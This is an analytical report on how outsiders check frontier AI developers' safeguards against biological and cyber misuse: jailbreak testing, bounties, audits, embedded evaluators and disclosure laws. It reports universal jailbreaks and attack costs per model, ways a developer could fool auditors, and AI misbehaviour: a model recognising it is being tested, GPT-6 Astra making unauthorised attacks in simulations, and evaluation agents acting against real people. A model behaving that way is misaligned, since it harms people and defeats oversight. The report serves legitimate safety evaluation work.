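Sometimes nobody outside the company confirms that the final fix works. In 2026, AISI found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5's cyberattack safeguards in six hours. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, a configuration problem in the deployed version kept AISI from verifying how well the last update worked.

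### How much effort it takes to defeat biology safeguards

The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which UK AISI published in December 2025, compares two leading systems released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply a publicly known jailbreak that defeated the first system's biology safeguards. Defeating the second system's safeguards took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, and required a new jailbreak.

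AISI had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested, so a tester's success is little help in comparing developers' safeguards. The effort needed to find a jailbreak is much more informative, but neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's account of the work included the hours AISI spent.

The fortyfold difference comes from one test on each of two systems, so it does not establish a general rate of progress, and AISI found that basic jailbreaks still worked on some other recent releases. It also measures expert time, and AISI expects that a novice would need far longer. AISI warns that an answer the model should have refused may still be wrong or too difficult for a novice to follow. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), by the leader of AISI's red team, compares about five hours for biological misuse with 10 minutes for other harmful content.

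The public cannot assume that a more capable model has better safeguards. In data from a public attack competition, AISI found that a model's general capability explained less than 10% of the variation in how well it resisted attack. The institute attributes most of the difference to how much work developers put into their defences.

Hours of expert work may become a poorer measure as attacks become automated. In February 2026 UK AISI announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. An attacker with such a tool mostly spends money rather than expert time. For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research nonprofit FAR.AI ran several hundred thousand prompts in total against four models and estimated what an attacker using its tools would pay to find a universal jailbreak for chemical, biological or cyber attacks.

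| Model | Estimated cost of a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | None found; probably over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None found; probably over $14,000 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Under $300 |
| Grok 4.5 | $58 across every domain tested; $24 for cyber alone |

These costs are for an attacker who puts in little effort. FAR.AI found that for some models, expertise increased the number of universal jailbreaks about tenfold. Even the better result, $14,000, is less than half the budget that Clymer and colleagues allow the novice in their safety case. But FAR.AI tested all four models under the same conditions and named them, so readers can compare the companies' safeguards.

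Franco (2026), who heads an AI security laboratory at the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, also tested Claude Fable 5 and concludes that even the best-tested models are "reliably breakable" by sustained automated attacks. This seems to contradict FAR.AI, but both results could be correct because the two tests measured different things. Franco used 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories and had three judge models check each apparent success. FAR.AI counted only jailbreaks that worked on more than three-quarters of the requests in a dangerous domain. A model can answer many scattered harmful requests even if FAR.AI's tools find no universal jailbreak.

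AISI has tested a different safeguard, filtering training data, for models with public weights. In October 2026 it reported that this was effective and selective in protein models, but might not survive fine-tuning.

Some outside biology tests measure a model's capabilities rather than its safeguards. Before the release of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI disabled its biology filters so that SecureBio could see more of what the model could do. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes the model as highly capable on all of SecureBio's biology benchmarks. A reader who sees only that "independent experts tested the model for biological risk" could easily mistake such a test for evidence that the safeguards are strong.

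### Bounties

Developers can reach more testers by offering a prize. In July 2025, OpenAI's *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) invited researchers to find one jailbreak that would make ChatGPT agent answer ten chemical and biological questions. A month later, OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offered $25,000 for the first such jailbreak of GPT-5, and $10,000 to the first team that got all ten answers using several jailbreaks. In April 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered $25,000 for answers to only five questions. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Bio Bug Bounty* (2026) made the scheme permanent and private and doubled the prize to $50,000.

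OpenAI announced the larger prize without saying whether anyone had won the smaller one. Participants can't say either, because they sign a non-disclosure agreement, which in the GPT-5.5 scheme covers every prompt, answer, finding and communication. A bounty run this way may well improve the safeguards, but it gives the public almost no evidence about them.

Anthropic, which also runs bounties, values public schemes for the number and variety of reports they bring in, and relies on expert teams to find subtler faults. But the companies judge jailbreaks by different standards. Anthropic is most concerned about a jailbreak that produces detailed, accurate answers to most questions in a domain. A jailbreak that answered four of OpenAI's five questions could fit that description and would pass FAR.AI's three-quarters mark, but it would not win OpenAI's full prize. One tester could therefore report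 "no universal jailbreak found" where another would report a successful jailbreak for the same weakness.

### When testers find nothing

When Anthropic introduced its classifiers, it reported that people had spent more than 3,000 hours attacking a protected system without finding a universal jailbreak for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The government testers, who had far more access, found universal jailbreaks in versions of those classifiers.

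Statistics puts a limit on what a clean result can show. Suppose testers make *n* independent attempts, each with the same unknown chance *p* of success. The probability that all of them fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which a clean result would occur only 5% of the time:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 300 failed attempts, the success rate could still be as high as 1%, which would let most attackers through within 100 attempts. To be 95% confident that an attacker has less than a 5% chance of getting through in 100 attempts, testers would need about 5,800 failures in a row.

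Even this bound is too low if the attempts are not independent. Suppose the 300 attempts were 30 ideas, each worded in ten ways, and all ten versions of an idea succeed or fail together. The testers have then made only 30 independent attempts, and the bound rises to about 10%.

Counting testers may be better than counting prompts. If 20 experts each spent a week trying to break a system's safeguards and all failed, up to 14% of similar experts might still succeed. Similarly, if universal jailbreaks turned up at a constant rate, 3,000 hours of testing without one would be consistent with a rate of one per 1,000 hours. Twenty-five people working full time would put in 1,000 hours in a week.

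The bound also assumes that future attempts are drawn at random from the same pool as the testers' attempts. This assumption fails for a determined attacker, who learns from each refusal and can wait for an update that introduces a fault. Failed attempts with familiar techniques, however many, do not limit the success rate of a new technique.

CAISI's tests of ChatGPT agent in 2025 show that a reassuring result can depend on when testers stop. CAISI found two security flaws, unrelated to biology, and at first thought attackers could not exploit them. After more analysis, it built an attack that worked about half the time, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. Other testers have much less time. Apollo Research had three days to test GPT-6 Astra for deception and sabotage. OpenAI published Apollo's caveat that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence, because the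 testing period was short and the model often recognised that it was being tested.

A test that finds no flaws is stronger evidence when the tester usually finds them. If AISI had full access to a system for several weeks and found no universal jailbreak, that would be surprising, and a good reason to think the system was better protected than its predecessors.

### Who pays, who sets the scope and who may publish

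The UK government funds AISI, but the institute depends on developers for access to their models. A company that disliked its findings could give it less access next time. So far this has not stopped the institute from publishing unwelcome results. In September 2026, it reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than OpenAI's earlier models. The institute also writes and reviews draft reports, including the kinds of headline claims it expects to make, before it receives a model. This makes it harder to switch to a milder question after seeing the results.

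The institute has been more guarded about biology. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) promises the public a clear and authoritative picture, but AISI does not name the system that an expert broke in 10 minutes. Journalists have accepted the same restriction. In The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), the red team gets instructions for making a lethal mixture from an AI system that the New York Times agreed not to name for safety reasons. Naming a weak system could attract attackers to it. That reason is weaker once the developer has fixed the fault, and withholding the name also protects a careless company from embarrassment.

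Specialists hired by a developer have a more obvious conflict of interest, since they may want to be hired again. The developer can also decide which version of the model they test and which safeguards are running. It helps when testers publish their own results, as SecureBio did in its report on GPT-5.6 Sol, because readers do not have to rely on what the developer chooses to report. By contrast, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) gives AISI's tests of the model's safeguards less than a page.

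In a bounty, the developer pays, chooses the questions, admits the participants and controls what they may publish, but paying only for success gives testers a strong incentive to find faults. Unaffiliated researchers have the most freedom on all these points, but they have the worst access and cannot match the developer's resources. For example, OpenAI used more than 700,000 hours of computing on high-end chips to search automatically for universal jailbreaks before it released GPT-5.6.

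### Legal protection for good-faith researchers

Outsiders who test safeguards without an invitation may lose access. OpenAI suspended its bans for AISI, but an unaffiliated researcher doing the same work looks like an attacker. Companies' terms can also forbid users to bypass safeguards, and it is not always clear how laws against breaking into computers apply to tricking a chatbot. A researcher without a legal department may decide not to test, or not to report the results.

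The remedy would be a promise, in a contract or a statute, that developers will not sue or permanently ban people who test in good faith. The main argument is that criminals ignore the terms, so the threat of enforcement mostly deters honest researchers. These researchers are also the only testers who choose their own questions and can publish without anyone's permission. Software companies have long had procedures for receiving reports of security flaws from strangers, and in September 2025 AISI and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre examined how far these could be adapted to AI safeguards. They don't carry over perfectly, because a developer can often fix a software flaw with a single patch, while a jailbreak may expose a weakness that takes months of retraining to remove.

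Developers can reply that an attacker who gets caught will claim to be a researcher. This is a serious objection to unconditional protection, but it is weaker if researchers have to register beforehand, use an agreed set of test questions, report their findings promptly and not publish jailbreaks that work. Someone who was actually trying to make a weapon would find it difficult to meet those conditions.

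Another security objection is that testing can cause harm. During a routine cyber evaluation in 2026, AI agents that AISI was running took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations, and the institute has since tightened its security. If this can happen at a government laboratory, developers have good reason not to give models without safeguards to everyone who asks. That risk justifies limiting special access, but it is not a reason to deny protection to people who test the public product, which attackers can already use.

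Privacy makes it hard for outsiders to measure how often real misuse gets past the safeguards, because they would need other people's conversations, which users have not agreed to show to strangers. Even OpenAI, when it simulated the release of GPT-5.6 Sol using past ChatGPT conversations, used only those from people who let it use their data to improve its models. Jailbreak researchers don't need other people's conversations, because they attack from their own accounts. Whether developers should log those attacks is harder to resolve, since testers want to keep their methods private and developers need logs to catch attackers. One compromise would be to let the developer read a registered tester's logs for security purposes but not train on them.

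Private bounties already offer some protection, but they require researchers to stay silent. Better terms would let researchers publish which system they tested, how long they spent and whether they succeeded, once the developer has had time to respond, while keeping the method confidential. For example, AISI's comparison of an attack that took 10 minutes with one that took seven hours gave the public useful evidence without revealing how to repeat either.

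## Independent audits of developers' claims

A red team could attack a developer's biology classifier for weeks without learning that the classifier was not running on another part of the service. Finding that gap requires an outside auditor, who examines the company's records and conduct as well as its model.

In an audit, an independent body examines whether a developer's claims and conduct meet stated criteria, then states a conclusion. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets out a detailed proposal for auditing AI developers. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former policy chief, runs the nonprofit AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI). He told Fortune (2026) that AVERI is a think tank and is not trying to sign up big companies as customers.

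An auditor defines in advance what would count as meeting a developer's claim, looks for evidence wherever the company keeps it, and signs a conclusion. If the conclusion is wrong, others can ask which record the auditor misread or never requested. A red team commits to much less because it reports only what happened when it attacked. Its statement that it found no jailbreak stays true even if someone finds one the next day.

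Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine whole companies. They warn against "abstraction errors", in which someone judges the overall risk from one component in isolation. Someone could have made this mistake by testing only Anthropic's biology classifiers while the classifiers were switched off for contractors.

### One claim from scope to opinion

Suppose a developer states that "all biology traffic is screened". The audit below is invented, but the fault it uncovers is modelled on Anthropic's.

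To audit a developer's claim that all traffic about biology is screened, the auditor first has to define its terms. "Traffic" might cover only the public chatbot, or also business customers, contractors and the company's own staff. "Screened" might mean that a classifier read each exchange, or that it could also block the answer. Exchanges about biology can't be identified without reading them, so the claim can only be true if a classifier reads everything. The auditor's criterion is therefore that, throughout a stated period, a working classifier read every exchange on every route to the model and could block the answer. The criterion also lists any exceptions, such as vetted scientists.

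Next, the auditor collects evidence, including the classifier's settings, the history of changes to them, and interviews with the engineers who can switch it off. The auditor also needs a complete list of routes to the model, and should not rely on the safeguards team for it. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report did not cover the contractor platforms, so an auditor who accepted its list of risks would have missed them too. Whoever pays the contractors would have known about the platforms.

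The auditor cannot read every exchange and has to take a sample. A sample from the classifier's own log can miss exchanges that never reached the classifier. Anthropic's faulty setting had also turned off the logging, so no sample from that log would have exposed the gap. Financial auditors face the same problem when they look for debts that a company has left out of its accounts. The company's list of debts does not include them, so auditors check whether payments made after the end of the year settled debts that should have been listed. An AI auditor can similarly draw the sample from billing or computing records, which exist whether or not the classifier ran, and check that each exchange in it reached the classifier.

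Even with the right records, a random sample can miss a small gap. If a share *s* of exchanges skipped the classifier, a sample of *n* exchanges contains at least one of them with probability 1 − (1 − *s*)ⁿ. The same formula gives an attacker's chance of getting through in *n* attempts. The first row of the table uses the 133 million exchanges from Anthropic's contractors and assumes, for illustration, that the whole service handled 20 billion in the same period.

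| Exchanges that skipped the classifier | Sample of 300 | Sample of 1,000 | Sample of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 133 million | 86% | 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1 million | 1.5% | 5% | 39% |
| 10,000 | 0.015% | 0.05% | 0.5% |

Sampling each route separately works much better. Since the classifiers screened nothing on the contractor platforms, a handful of exchanges from there would have been enough to reveal the gap. But auditors can't sample a route that nobody has listed. In a second incident that The Next Web describes, a few contractors exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, a credential that lets software use a model. For about two weeks, the key gave access to Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, without biology classifiers that block exchanges. Anthropic learned of this from an outside tip in April 2026, and an auditor would probably have needed a tip too.

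The auditor then reports the gap's cause, size and duration, and the kind of people who had access. Under the proposal from Brundage and colleagues, the company may correct factual errors but not influence the conclusion. In this example, the published opinion might be that the claim was false as stated, because the classifier read every sampled exchange on the public and business services but none on the contractor platforms. The company's board, and in some cases a regulator, would receive the full report.

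A favourable opinion on this claim would not show that the classifier catches dangerous requests, because the claim could still be true if the classifier read everything and blocked nothing. To assess whether it catches them, the auditor needs a separate criterion and evidence from attacks on the system.

### Levels of assurance

Auditors differ in how much they take on trust, and Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show readers how much. The auditor's access grows with the assurance level and the audit's scope, and can include the model's internals, training processes, staff interviews, and records of governance and computing use. The third column below, which is not part of the proposal, illustrates the levels by applying them to the screening claim.

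| Level | What the auditor does | For the screening claim | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Relies heavily on company information, mostly about one system | Tests one product and accepts the company's account of where the classifier runs | Best existing practice; recommended baseline |
| AAL-2 | Sees more non-public information, relies less on company statements and considers company-wide risk | Also reads settings and incident records and covers contractors and staff | Near-term goal for the leading developers |
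| AAL-3 | Takes still less for granted | Draws traffic records directly from the company's systems | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Can rule out significant deception by the company | Would detect forged records or a hidden second service | Not yet feasible |

An audit can be useful even if it can't rule out deception. Anthropic's gap was an accident, and an AAL-2 auditor who asked about every route could have found it. But a company that wanted to mislead an AAL-2 auditor might well succeed, so the auditor's opinion should state which level the audit reached. The proposal applies only to models whose weights are private.

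### What outside reviewers have examined

METR has done much of the published work closest to an audit, but its reviews of developers' risk reports cover dangers other than misuse. Its first review, in October 2025, covered an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage, in which a model undermines the company's work of its own accord. Anthropic gave METR the unredacted report and a draft of its own internal review, answered written questions and let METR interview key employees. In March 2026, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* covered the equivalent report on Claude Opus 4.6 and assessed separately whether Anthropic had supplied adequate information and whether its analysis was rigorous.

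That separation was useful in May, when METR reviewed Anthropic's argument that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion but found that the report did not adequately support it. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only the report, but that evidence from after the model's release had persuaded it. A reader who learned only that METR agreed the risk was very low would not know about these problems with the report.

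METR's reviews of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report show how much an auditor's terms can vary. For the section on misalignment, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the report's internal version. Anthropic could veto publication, though it made no redactions and METR changed none of its conclusions. METR had much more access for the section on automated research. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), it accepted that the risk from Anthropic's models in July was low, but disagreed with Anthropic on an important point, finding it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

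When auditors get deeper access, the public may be able to check less of their evidence. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which drew on the same access, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and list the kinds of evidence it could not discuss. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He defends them on the grounds that the details are commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. Readers therefore have to rely on METR's record. METR has been willing to publish disagreements, which is a good reason to give its favourable opinions some weight.

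None of this work shows whether anyone's biology safeguards are adequate. The closest thing to an audit of such safeguards is SecureBio's review of the chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August report. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that SecureBio published a pilot review of the previous report but needs Anthropic's approval to publish this one. A favourable published review would be some evidence for Anthropic's case. If no review appears, the public will not know whether SecureBio found nothing of interest or found something that Anthropic would not let it publish.

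A compliance review is narrower and checks only whether a developer followed its own safety framework. In the 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to commission one about once a year, limited to the policy's main procedures. Such a review could reveal that a company skipped a test or missed a deadline, but not that the framework itself requires too little.

### Evaluators inside the companies

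On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to host "embedded evaluators", outsiders who work inside the company with access like an employee's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same. Amodei said evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". But Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that, as of 5 October, both companies were still seeking strict control over publication, according to people familiar with the talks. Anthropic replied that this did not describe all its discussions. OpenAI said it was not asking to approve the full text of reports.

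On 15 October, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. Anthropic is developing three tiers of access, according to Reuters.

| Tier | Access | Right to publish | Evaluator named |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Narrow investigations | Needs Anthropic's approval | SecureBio |
| Second | More information | No approval needed; Anthropic can redact, and evaluators can object publicly | None |
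| Third | Similar to an employee's | Similar to the second tier | METR |

SecureBio, the evaluator looking at biological weapons, is in the lowest tier. Anthropic says its other partnerships are at an early stage and that it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom after the current review. That decision will probably matter more for public trust in misuse safeguards than METR's desk space.

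Even METR cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic withholds the architecture because evaluators may also work for other companies, though it may share these details with internal approval when the stakes are high enough. The ban on seeing customer data would seriously hamper an audit of misuse safeguards, just as privacy already hampers outside testing. An auditor could still compare counts of exchanges without reading them and ask Anthropic's staff to run agreed searches.

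OpenAI signed its first agreements on 16 November, with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Their initial work covers model alignment and safeguards during training and internal use, so it does not test whether members of the public can get help with a weapon. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the access falls short of what Altman promised. Apollo, for example, will have six people inside OpenAI for four months and will publish two reports. It cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

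Interviews are only useful if employees feel free to talk. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* reported in October that OpenAI had dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were dismissed because of how they communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. One said his former colleagues were now afraid to speak. Whatever the reason for the dismissals, auditors at OpenAI will need a way to hear from staff who are afraid to speak.

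### Checking that the audited safeguard is the one in use

Developers can change a safeguard soon after an audit. In August 2026, Anthropic narrowed the range of biology requests its Fable 5 classifier blocks, which would have made any earlier audit of that classifier partly out of date. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to state the conditions under which their findings hold, and want the findings to lapse automatically when those conditions change.

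Version records are the easiest way to notice a change. The developer keeps a digital fingerprint of each version of the classifier and its settings, with the dates when it was in use. A fingerprint is a short code calculated from a file, and changing even one character of the file almost certainly changes the code. The auditor can compare the fingerprint of the version it examined with that of the version the developer says is running. Because the developer writes the records, this comparison is much more likely to reveal an honest mistake than a lie.

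With continuing access, an auditor can run its own automatic checks, such as counting every hour how many exchanges the model handled and how many the classifier screened, without seeing what anyone wrote. On Anthropic's contractor platforms, the two counts would have differed by roughly 400,000 exchanges a day, a gap that would be hard to overlook. But someone has to watch the counts, which still come from the developer's systems, and comparing them would not reveal a route whose traffic was missing from both.

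In an unannounced check, the auditor uses ordinary-looking accounts to send requests that the classifier should block, so the check doesn't rely on the developer's records. This addresses the "Volkswagen problem" discussed by Rozenshtein and Brundage (2026), named after the carmaker whose software recognised emissions tests and cut pollution only during them. If an auditor checked every route to the model on an unpredictable day each month, the auditor would catch a complete failure on any of them within about two months. The auditor would also need accounts on closed platforms, including those for contractors, and someone at the company would have to arrange these without warning the safeguards team. A blocked request shows only that the safeguard worked for that account at that moment.

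Attestation by secure hardware aims to let an auditor check which software a developer has loaded without relying on the developer's word. Some processors can calculate a fingerprint of the software they load and sign it with a secret key stored in the chip. The auditor checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of the approved version. A developer without the key cannot forge a valid signature, even if it controls all the logs.

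The method shows what ran on a particular machine, but not that all traffic went through that machine. It might also have missed Anthropic's fault. If the setting that switched off the classifiers came with each request, rather than being part of the software the chip measured, the fingerprint would have been correct throughout. A stronger design would have the model's own measured software withhold every answer until the classifier had signed an approval. Even then, the auditor would have to trust the chip's manufacturer. Researchers with physical access to such chips have repeatedly found ways around their protections, and the developer or its cloud partner always has that access.

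For now, the most practical combination seems to be automatic counts on every route to catch accidents quickly and unannounced checks to make deception riskier, neither of which needs new hardware.

### Money, capacity, standards and leaks

Auditors who depend on a developer for income have a reason to be lenient. *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* (Tom's Guide) reports that Anthropic will directly pay its first embedded evaluator, Faculty, which belongs to the consulting firm Accenture. Accenture and Anthropic already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess, and Faculty's connection to Anthropic through Accenture seems hard to reconcile with that.

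METR takes no payment for its evaluations, and in August 2026 it announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. But according to METR's *Featured Research*, developers do give it access and free use of their models. They could withdraw both, so refusing payment removes only part of METR's dependence on them. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors disclose their financial ties, that standard contracts stop companies from shopping for a friendly auditor, and that people wait before moving between auditors and developers. Another option is for a separate body, rather than the company, to choose the auditor and pay it from a common fund. Several of Brundage's co-authors work at METR, Apollo and Transluce, which stand to gain if audits become normal.

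The shortage of qualified people is harder to fix. Jacob Krell, a security specialist, says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." Anthropic compares its arrangement to the examiners regulators place inside large banks, and Krell points out that banks get whole teams of them. He is right about a full audit, but six people could check a claim as narrow as the one about biology traffic. Most of that work requires ordinary engineers and access to records. Judging whether an answer would help someone make a weapon takes biology specialists, who are scarcer. Brundage told Fortune that existing accounting and testing firms could move into the field. Those firms could supply engineers fairly quickly but would have to bring in biologists.

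Auditors also lack a settled standard, which matters much less for factual claims than for judgements. An auditor can establish whether a classifier processed every exchange even if nobody agrees how safe a model should be, but it cannot certify that safeguards are "sufficient" until someone defines the word. If developers define it, audits could become the box-ticking that Brundage and colleagues fear. They propose an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the board that oversees the auditors of American public companies, which could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Until something like it exists, a careless AI auditor risks mainly its reputation. Auditors could start checking factual claims now, since such checks would have revealed several of the worst failures.

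Developers reasonably fear leaks. An auditor of biology safeguards might hold working jailbreaks and details of how the model could help an attacker, and METR had two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key for using public models in one and probed METR's public systems in the other, though METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive. Keeping the most dangerous material on the developer's premises and hardware reduces the risk, as does the rule that METR's embedded staff may not share that material with colleagues on other projects.

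Some of the other precautions would damage the audit. Reuters reports that the companies and evaluators have discussed having employees watch embedded evaluators at work, which could discourage staff from speaking to the evaluators. They have also discussed barring evaluators at one company from working at another at the same time. This would protect trade secrets, but there are so few qualified people that some developers would be left without an auditor. Auditors also couldn't tell one company that a rival had just found its own classifiers switched off.

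## Laws that require disclosure and audits

At the end of 2026, no American law requires AI companies to admit an auditor, so they can bargain over who audits them and what the auditor may publish. Illinois will require this starting in 2028. Laws in California and the European Union already require developers to publish safety documents or file them with a regulator, and a New York law will do the same starting in January 2027.

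The table compares these four laws with the accord that six companies signed at the White House in September 2026. The operations in the second row are the calculations a developer performs to train a model, and their number is a rough measure of the model's scale.

| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 | In force since January 2026 | In force from 1 January 2027 | In force from 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits from 2028 | Voluntary |
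| Who is covered | General-purpose models; safety duties above 10²⁵ operations | Models above 10²⁶ operations; most duties need revenue over $500 million | As in California | As in California | Six signatories |
| Told to the public | Summaries, where needed to reduce risk | Safety framework; report at each release | As in California | As in California, plus a redacted audit report | Nothing specified |
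| Told in confidence | Full framework and model report | Incidents; risks from internal use | Incidents | Incidents; risks from internal use | Audit reports, to a board committee |
| Deadline for incidents | 2 to 15 days, by type of harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | None |
| Outside check | External evaluators, with exceptions; the Commission can test models | None required | None required | Annual audit | Auditor or evaluator chosen by the company |
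| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | None stated |

### The three state laws

California's *SB 53* (2025) requires a large developer to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe how the company sets capability thresholds, applies safeguards and uses third parties to check them. With each new frontier model, the developer must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and the role third parties played. It can include these summaries in a system card. Catastrophic risk includes expert-level help with a biological weapon that contributes to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people.

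The report is due by the time the model is released, which the law defines as making it available to others for use. If a public model is above the computing threshold, its developer can no longer postpone the report by calling the model "experimental", as Google did with Gemini 2.5 Pro. But the developer can comply without publishing any figure for how often its safeguards fail. The law requires a description of the developer's approach and a summary of its assessments, and lets the developer choose the tests and the passing mark.

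The duty to report incidents is narrow too. Except when a model deceives its own developer, an incident counts only if it has already harmed someone. If an outsider discovered a universal jailbreak for biology, that would not qualify. The eleven months when Anthropic's classifiers were off for its contractors almost certainly would not qualify either, because Anthropic found no resulting harm. According to the California Assembly, lawmakers deliberately narrowed some categories of incident to those that cause actual harm. As a result, the state will receive fewer trivial reports, but it may not learn that a safeguard has failed until after a disaster.

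New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was originally stricter. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) notes that the final text dropped third-party audits and whistleblower protections. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that an amendment cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the amendment in March 2026. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, which is used to supervising large companies, will administer the law.

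Illinois has gone further and will require large developers to hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance with the law and assess their internal controls, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The duty starts on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large developer if that is later.

The engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which dates from before final passage, requires that the auditor get all the material it reasonably needs, including unredacted copies of whatever the developer has published. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and payment may not depend on the result. The developer still picks and pays the auditor, and it may forbid copying and note-taking or require the auditor to read everything on the developer's premises.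 Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

In the engrossed text of the Illinois bill, the audit covers a whole section, including its ban on materially false statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk. An auditor who took this ban seriously would have to check whether a company's published claims about its biology safeguards, such as classifiers, were true. But the auditor has to report only whether the company has "substantially complied", not whether the remaining risk is acceptable, so a developer whose framework calls for weak safeguards could pass every year.

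### The European Union

The EU AI Act covers companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU, wherever they are based. It presumes that a model poses systemic risk if training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Providers of these models must test them (including with adversarial attacks), reduce the risks they find, and report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office.

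The Act gives little detail on how to do this. A code of practice, finished in July 2025, provides that detail for developers that choose to sign it, and other developers must show compliance another way. The code's safety and security chapter requires every signatory to assess four categories of risk, one of which covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Signatories send the AI Office their safety framework and a report on each model, which must justify why the remaining risk is acceptable. This report is closer to a safety case than anything the American states require. Signatories must also normally use independent external evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already known to be safe or they search and find nobody qualified. The second exception could matter a good deal in biology, where qualified evaluators are scarce.

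The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents and information, evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and order a provider to reduce a risk or withdraw a model from the market. For models on sale before August 2025, providers have until August 2027 to comply.

A request for information is a natural first use of these powers, because it takes the Commission little effort and obliges the company to answer. It is not a finding of wrongdoing, so receiving one should barely change anyone's opinion of a developer's safeguards. An order to strengthen the safeguards, however, would be strong evidence that they had been inadequate.

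### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page accord. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes its terms. Each company agreed to monitor its models in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and to have an internal team check that the monitoring works. Each also agreed to work with an "independent external auditor or evaluator" and to appoint an independent board committee to receive the reports.

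The auditor assesses whether a company's controls, monitoring and detection are operating as intended. This is useful for misuse safeguards, but each company decides what it intends its controls to do. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord establishes no common auditor or single method of testing. The accord also doesn't require anyone to publish audit findings, so an auditor could find serious faults and the public might never hear of them.

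Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that the accord has no formal enforcement mechanism. Trump called it "morally binding". In *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026), the head of a firm that sells AI assurance criticises the accord under a headline alleging a "giant loophole". Her firm would gain from stricter rules on who may audit, but the weakness is clear from the accord's own wording.

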